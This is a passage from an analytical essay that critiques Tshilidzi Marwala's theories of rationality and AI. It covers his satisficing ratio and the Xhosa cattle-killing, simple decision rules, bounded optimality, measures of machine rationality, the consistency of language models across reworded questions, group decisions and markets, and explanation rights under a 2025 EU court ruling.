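Marwala was aware that an all-or-nothing standard left something to explain. If people are so irrational, he asked, why do societies seem to function? He answers that a partly irrational process can still satisfice, or give an acceptable result, when its irrational part has little influence. He sets out five steps for checking this:

1. Collect the information needed for the decision.
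2. Outline the process for making it.
3. Label each step of the process rational or irrational.
4. Assess whether the rational steps can marginalize the irrational ones.
5. If they can, the result is satisficing. If they can't, it isn't.

For the fourth step he borrows the signal-to-noise ratio from information theory:

R = power of the rational part / power of the irrational part

He suggests tracing how each part affects the decision and comparing the effects, which he admits is difficult. He doesn't say how large R has to be.

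Masindi's case shows how the ratio could work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the operation raises his chance of survival by 30 percentage points and a delay caused by the astrologer lowers it by 0.1. Then R = 300, and the astrologer hardly matters. Marwala also imagines an astrologer who recommends swallowing a lithium battery. If that lowers Masindi's chance by 60 points, R = 0.5 and the operation can't make up for the harm.

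Marwala's historical example is the Xhosa cattle-killing. In April 1856 Nongqawuse, a girl of about 15, reported that spirits had told the Xhosa to kill their cattle and destroy their crops. She said that in return the dead would rise and the spirits would sweep the European settlers into the sea. Marwala writes that about 95% of the community obeyed, which gives R = 5/95, or about 0.05. He concludes that the process had no chance of a satisficing outcome and reports that the population fell from 127,000 to 27,000.

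Historians' figures differ from Marwala's. They estimate that about 85% of Xhosa men killed their cattle, which would make R about 0.18. Roughly 40,000 people starved, and at least as many left home in search of food. The population counts they usually cite cover only the colonial territory of British Kaffraria, which had 105,000 people at the start of 1857 and 37,500 at the end, or fewer than 27,000 by a lower count. Marwala's final figure is close to the lower count, but his starting figure is 22,000 too high for that territory. He also attributes the whole decline to famine and deaths, though migration caused much of it.

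The calculation would still be wrong with the correct percentage, because 5/95 is a ratio of people, and Marwala's method requires the causal effect of each part of the process. If 95% of a farming community wore charms for rain but planted as usual, R would be 0.05 even though the harvest would be normal. R would be 19 if only 5% of families killed their cattle, but those families could still starve. The Xhosa starved because they had destroyed their food, so a causal estimate would begin with the roughly 400,000 cattle they killed and the corn they had left.

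Nobody could have used the share of people who obeyed as a warning either, since it became clear only as the disaster unfolded. Labelling the steps is also harder than Marwala suggests. A cattle disease called lung sickness was already killing Xhosa herds, and the prophecy described the living cattle as contaminated. Someone who slaughtered a sick animal may have had a reason Marwala would accept, though it would not have justified destroying corn.

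Marwala extends the method to missing information, which he says a decision maker may ignore if the observed information has much more power. But people usually can't measure the power of information they don't have. They can estimate how much they would expect it to improve their decision, and compare that with the time, money or effort needed to get it.

### When a simple rule does better

Marwala expects more information and computation to produce better decisions. Researchers who study ecological rationality, or how well a decision rule suits its environment, have found cases where a simple rule does better. With one such rule, take-the-best, a person judging which of two cities is larger starts with the most reliable clue, such as whether each has a major football team. If only one city has a team, she picks that city and stops. Otherwise she moves to the next clue, and she guesses if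 no clue separates the cities.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes tests on many data sets in which take-the-best predicted new cases better than linear regression, particularly with few cases to learn from. Tallying, which just counts the clues in favour of each option, also predicted better than linear regression.

This happens because an analyst with little data can estimate weights so badly that equal weights would predict better. Suppose two independent clues, each with a variance of 1, have true weights of 1.2 and 0.8. Giving each a weight of 1 puts both weights off by 0.2, which adds 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 to the expected squared error of a prediction. A regression on a small sample might give weights that are right on average but have a standard error of 0.5 each, which adds 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. With 25 times as much data, the standard errors fall to 0.1 and the regression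 adds only 0.02, less than equal weights do.

More data can reverse this result, which partly helps Marwala's argument. Critics have also weakened the case for simple rules. Nick Chater, Mike Oaksford and colleagues found that standard machine-learning algorithms, which the original contests left out, did just as well as take-the-best. The rule takes little effort to use, but someone first has to do the work of ranking the clues by reliability. A computer can also run take-the-best. The findings count against Marwala's assumption mainly where records are scarce, as with a new disease or a rare kind of financial crisis.

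### The best procedure for the price

Bounded optimality keeps Marwala's interest in optimizing but changes what the chooser optimizes. An essay on Edge, a website where scientists explain ideas, describes a bounded-optimal agent as one that optimizes the algorithm for choosing an action, and not the action itself. Working out that a pedestrian needs pulling from the path of a car is of little use if it takes more than a few seconds. The cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths, who applies a similar idea to human thinking under the name "resource rationality", credits bounded optimality to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In symbols, the best program is:

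l* = argmax V(l, M, E)

Here l ranges over all the programs that machine M can run, and V is the expected utility of running l on M in environment E. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a 1995 paper by Russell and Devika Subramanian, argues in detail that designers can build such programs and prove them optimal for their machines.

Suppose a correct decision is worth $100, a wrong one is worth nothing, and a firm can choose among three procedures. The numbers are invented, except for Epoch AI's figure of a 13-fold annual fall, which the last column applies to the cost of analysis.

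| Procedure | Chance of being right | Cost | Net value | Net value a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | 80% | $0 | $80 | $80.00 |
| Short analysis | 95% | $5 | $90 | $94.62 |
| Full analysis | 99% | $26 | $73 | $97.00 |

The firm should use the short analysis at first, even though the full one is right more often, and switch to the full one a year later. This makes Marwala's thesis more exact, since cheaper computing changes which procedure is best and by how much. Marwala gives no rule for when to stop analysing, but he could get one by applying his definition of net utility to procedures as well as to options.

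### What the thesis adds to Simon

Simon had already tied the limits to the chooser's own capacities, and he listed limited computing capacity among the constraints that a chooser may have to take as given. On his theory, getting a computer changes the limits because it changes the chooser's capacities. By calling the limits "flexible", Marwala therefore corrects only readers who thought they were permanent.

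Marwala goes beyond Simon by treating a person and a machine as a single decision-maker, and by predicting how this will affect an economy. In 2015 he argued that markets become more efficient as more traders are machines. In 2017 he suggested that an economy of rational machines would probably follow neoclassical economics, which assumes rational agents, and that one divided equally between people and machines would be half neoclassical and half behavioural.

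These predictions are less well supported than the claim that AI moves the limits on rationality. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023) points out that bounded rationality can also describe artificial agents with limited computation, so machines would not make an economy fully neoclassical. A market of humans and machines also need not behave like an average of its members. A trader who buys a faster machine can search more options, but her problem becomes harder if her rivals buy one too.

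Marwala's argument is strongest for decisions with a clear goal, plenty of relevant records and quick feedback. A traveller in the 1950s who wanted the cheapest flight under 30 hours might have satisficed because checking each route took a phone call. Her grandchild can compare hundreds of routes in seconds without being more intelligent or patient. Meehl's formulas and the falling price of AI suggest that many other decisions are like this. Researchers can test the thesis on such decisions by giving two groups the same goal, letting only one use AI, and comparing how well they choose.

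## Machine rationality: whether it can be complete, measured or greater than ours

In his December 2018 paper on the limits of AI, Marwala argued that if technology only moves the limits on rational choice, a machine will always fall short of full rationality. He concluded that machines can be "logical but never fully rational", though he also wrote that they can be more rational than humans. Later that month he proposed a way to measure rationality, and in February 2019 he argued that machine rationality is subjective.

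### The case against full rationality

He gives four reasons:

1. A machine never has complete information, and giving a model more inputs can make it less accurate.
2. The statistician George Box wrote that "all models are wrong", and Marwala infers that a decision based on a wrong model can't be rational.
3. Computers keep improving, and quantum computers may take over when ordinary chips stop getting faster, but computing must reach some physical limit.
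4. In most practical problems, nobody can confirm that the best solution found is the best there is.

The Next Web's *Moving beyond ‘all models are wrong’ and into rational AI* (2018) took the paper to mean that machines are "nearly always wrong and virtually incapable of being rational", which is a stronger claim than the paper's four reasons support.

The demand for complete information goes beyond Marwala's definition of rationality. A chooser who maximizes net utility should stop collecting information when collecting more is likely to lower net utility. The computing limit matters only for problems big enough to reach it, and comparing four flight routes is too small a problem.

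A wrong model can still lead to the right decision, although Marwala writes that "a wrong premise cannot result in a rational outcome". To adapt an example from his 2017 paper, suppose someone is deciding whether to take an umbrella to fetch the mail. Carrying it reduces utility by 1 unit and getting wet reduces it by 10, so the umbrella is worth carrying if the chance of rain is above 10%. If the true chance is 50%, a model that estimates 95% is badly wrong but still leads to the right choice. A model that estimates 8% leads to the wrong choice, although its error is slightly smaller. Marwala is therefore also mistaken that "the more wrong the model is the less rational the decision is", because an error does harm only when it changes which option looks best.

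Most of the argument therefore rests on optimization. A minimization problem is convex if the function is bowl-shaped and the possible solutions have no gaps between them. A search that keeps going downhill then ends at the global optimum, the best possible solution. A non-convex function can have several valleys, and the search may stop in one that isn't the deepest. Marwala says practical, complex problems are non-convex, so we can never know whether we have found the best solution.

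But a proof can sometimes settle a question that a search can't. The function f(x) = x⁴ − 2x² is not convex, because it has valleys at x = −1 and x = 1 with a hump between them. It can also be written as (x² − 1)² − 1. A square is never negative, so f never goes below −1. It equals −1 at the bottom of both valleys, so both are global optima. In *Relative rationality*, Marwala compares non-convex problems to number theory, where he says we don't know the highest prime number for sure. But Euclid proved more than 2,000 years ago that there is no highest prime, which no search through the numbers could have shown.

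Marwala's flight example is non-convex too, because a traveller can't take a blend of two routes. Marwala mentions thousands of possible routes, then settles the choice by noting that the shortest distance is a straight line. A method called branch and bound uses similar reasoning. It sorts the options into groups and works out the best result that any option in each group could achieve. If flying from Johannesburg to Dubai and on to New York takes at least 22 hours in the air, every itinerary through Dubai takes longer than the 18-hour direct flight, and the program can discard them all without checking connections. In 2006 a program called Concorde used related methods to prove that one tour of 85,900 points on a computer chip was the shortest possible.

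Proving that a choice is the best can take impractically long for large problems, so Marwala is right about many cases. Even in those cases, he shows only that a machine can't confirm that its choice is the best, though it may be.

### A score for rationality

Marwala (2018), in *Can rationality be measured?*, divides rational decision making into information, a model and optimization, but he scores only the last two. He finds it hard to tell how imperfect information is, so he counts it through its effect on the model's accuracy:

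R = model accuracy × (utility achieved / highest possible utility)

If a model is right 90% of the time and the decision achieves 95% of the highest possible utility, R = 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. Multiplying by a separate information score of 0.8 would lower this to 0.684. But this would penalize missing information twice, since that missing information has already made the model less accurate.

Accuracy is a poor guide to decisions when one kind of error matters much more than another. In the 2007 conflict study, 392 of the 26,737 test records were disputes, and the neural network classified 74% of the records correctly. A model that always predicted peace would have scored higher on Marwala's measure, with 98.5% correct, but it would be useless for preventing wars because it would miss every dispute.

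The optimization score depends on where the utility scale starts. With utility as 1/hours, the 24-hour route via London scores 18/24 = 0.75. With utility as hours saved compared with the 36-hour Dubai route, London saves 12 hours and the direct flight saves 18, so London scores 0.67. Both scales rank the routes in the same order, and the zero point is arbitrary in standard expected utility theory.

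Calculating this score also requires knowing the highest possible utility, which Marwala says is usually unknowable. He therefore limits the score to convex problems, which by his own account excludes most practical decisions. Branch and bound partly overcomes this limitation. If a program has found a solution worth 95 and shown that no solution can be worth more than 100, the score is at least 0.95, even if the true optimum is unknown.

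The measure reversed Marwala's 2013 position. In the preface to the 2021 book he is more cautious again, and treats rationality as subjective because it is hard to measure. That inference is weak, because a quantity can be hard to measure without depending on who measures it, as with the number of fish in Lake Victoria.

### Whether machine rationality is subjective

The 2019 paper, *Relative rationality*, has better arguments for subjectivity. In one example, Thendo wants to fly from Johannesburg to Cairo and finds two flights with exactly the same utility. A machine in his position would have to choose at random, and Marwala calls the choice subjective because utility doesn't decide it. But the choice is arbitrary rather than subjective, because it doesn't reflect anyone's point of view. Anyone who accepts the utilities will agree that both flights are optimal and that a detour through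 London at twice the price is not.

He is on firmer ground when a decision has several goals. An aircraft designer wants strength and low fuel consumption, and stronger materials tend to be heavier. She has to decide how much weight to give each goal. Here are four invented designs, with scores out of 10:

| Design | Strength | Fuel economy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 |
| B | 7 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 9 |
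| D | 5 | 5 |

If strength gets more than two thirds of the weight, A has the highest total. If it gets less than one third, C does, and in between B does. These three designs form the Pareto frontier, where improving on one goal means doing worse on the other. B beats D on both goals, so choosing D would be a mistake whatever the weights. Marwala calls the choice of a point on the frontier "completely subjective". The 2021 book has an appendix called "Subjectivity vs Relativity", and "relative" seems the better word here, since each design on the frontier is rational relative to certain weights.

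Marwala also thinks the number of inputs an engineer gives a model is subjective, because too few leave out useful information and too many make the model needlessly complex. The engineer can mostly settle this by testing, for example by fitting the model with 5, 10 and 20 inputs and keeping the version that predicts new cases best. Finally, he argues that training on data from subjective humans produces subjective machines. That is a fair concern about records of human judgments, such as past loan decisions, but not about temperature readings.

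### Metz's objection

In a public dialogue with Marwala, the philosopher Thaddeus Metz questioned the goal of maximizing utility. He argued that it would be irrational for AI to decide "only in ways that maximize outcomes" and that it is also rational to observe human rights, according to the University of Johannesburg's *Rational machines are no threat to humanity, says UJ’s Prof Marwala*.

In an opinion piece, *UJ’s Prof Tshilidzi Marwala explores whether AI can make us more rational*, Marwala lists uses of AI that he attributes to its greater rationality, including combat drones that "maximise enemy casualties". Killing soldiers who were trying to surrender would serve that goal.

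A utility maximizer would violate one person's rights to prevent two similar violations by somebody else, even if its designer gave each violation a large negative utility, as Marwala could suggest in reply. At −1,000 per violation, for example, one violation would total −1,000 and two would total −2,000. If rights forbid this trade, the machine must rule out options that violate them and choose the best of the rest. It would still be optimizing, but it would sometimes pass over the option with the highest utility, which is irrational by Marwala's definition.

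### Whether machines are more rational than people

The opinion piece also mentions AI in hospitals, aircraft and banks. Wide use is weak evidence that AI is rational, since a bank may use a model only because it costs less than a loan officer.

The claim that machines are more rational than humans also assumes that rationality comes in degrees, which Marwala's indivisibility principle rules out. His best reply would be to apply the principle only to full rationality and use the 2018 measure for how close a decision maker comes to it. A score of 1 would then mean full rationality, and 0.855 would be closer to it than 0.7. But he would have to withdraw his 2013 objection to Tsang.

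Marwala would also need scores for people, and he writes that human accuracy is not easy to quantify in advance. Researchers can get around this by giving people and machines the same cases, as in the studies that Meehl reviewed. Whether the machines do better may then vary by task.

Marwala's main evidence that machines can be more rational than people is their consistency. In *Artificial Intelligence and Asymmetric Information Theory*, Marwala and Hurwitz (2015) describe a thought experiment in which people rank 20 paintings by value and often rank them quite differently ten days later. Real studies support the claim that people are inconsistent. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites research in which graders disagreed with their own earlier marks. In a British clinical examination for doctors, differences in examiners' strictness changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results.

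The evidence on machines is more mixed. A fitted model like those Marwala used in his conflict studies always gives the same output for the same input. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and rewording a question can change their answer. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) includes a mathematics problem that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered correctly in its original wording. On seven rewordings with the same meaning, the model gave the right answer twice, the same wrong answer three times and no usable answer twice.

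The best models are much steadier. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into families of four. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and closely related questions. A system that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four questions right 0.97⁴ = 88.5% of the time, so much of the drop may come from occasional mistakes adding up. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers.

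People don't necessarily do better. On SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning and trick questions, the human baseline is 83.7%, from only nine participants, and Claude Fable scored 81.9%. The SimpleBench team has since crossed out its statement that people outperform every model. One practical advantage of machines is that an engineer can run the same model on hundreds of rewordings of a question and measure its inconsistency before anyone relies on it.

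### Groups and markets

In the 2021 book, Marwala also asks whether a population of machines decides more rationally than a single machine. He had earlier simulated stock trading with committees of neural-network agents in *Multi-agent Approaches to Economic Modeling*, a chapter from one of his previous books.

Whether a group of people judges better than an individual depends on how the group works. Collins, in *Group decision making*, reports strong evidence that combining separate judgments works better than relying on individuals. In Francis Galton's example, the median guess of an ox's weight was 0.8% off. Discussion can make a group's judgment worse. Collins, in *Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie’s Wiser*, lists findings that deliberating groups are more overconfident and more likely to stick with a failing plan, though he warns that many of them rest on single studies.

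For machines, it matters how similar their errors are. If N models have unbiased errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is:

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

Averaging ten models with independent errors cuts the variance to a tenth of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls only to 82%, and averaging ten identical copies doesn't reduce it at all.

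Voting has a different problem, because machines that are each consistent can be inconsistent as a group. Suppose three machines assess a loan that requires both a sufficient income and a clean credit record. The first finds that the applicant has both and approves. The second finds only the income sufficient, the third finds only the record clean, and both refuse. Most of the machines then accept the income and most accept the record, yet most refuse the loan. *Rationality, Reasoning, and Group Agency* draws on results of this kind to argue that groups have to reason deliberately to stay rational.

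Marwala supports his claims about markets with arguments and anecdotes. Marwala and Hurwitz expect AI traders to find much the same information, which would make markets more efficient and reduce the number of trades. In their example, a seller values a good at $10, a buyer values it at $15, and they agree on $13. They say this trade couldn't happen if both knew the good's true value. That may be right for a share that both want only for its future income, but peanuts can be worth more to a hungry buyer than to a farmer with a barn full of them, no matter how much each knows.

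Marwala (2018), in *Are South African markets efficient, asks UJ's Prof Tshilidzi Marwala*, gives the example of Steinhoff, whose market value fell from R104 billion in 2015 to R9 billion in 2018. He says its managers seem to have withheld information from shareholders. Faster trading programs would not have fixed that, because they would have analysed the same misleading accounts. He also treats the rand's rise after the appointment of a new finance minister as a sign of inefficiency, but an efficient market should respond to news that could change economic policy. If AI traders use similar models, their errors will be correlated and may move prices in the same wrong direction.

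### Rational explanations

In the 2021 book, Marwala proposes that explanations of machine decisions must be rational "to prevent these decisions from being challenged". In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice gave explanations nearly the opposite purpose in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, partly so that the customer could contest the decision, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

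A logical explanation would fail this test if it didn't describe how the system had reached its result. An accurate explanation could still give grounds to challenge the decision, for example by revealing that the company had used outdated records. Füchslin and Flumini ask for less than Marwala. They argue that describing how a machine learning system learned its task is sufficient, and that explaining how it performs that task is desirable but not necessary. A description of the learning process would not tell the customer why this application had failed.

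The court suggested that a company might explain a result by saying how different personal data would have changed it. Marwala's counterfactual method could do this well by searching for the smallest change in income or payment history that would turn a refusal into an approval. The causal problem in his conflict studies would not arise, because the customer is asking how the model responds to different inputs, which the company can find out by running the model.
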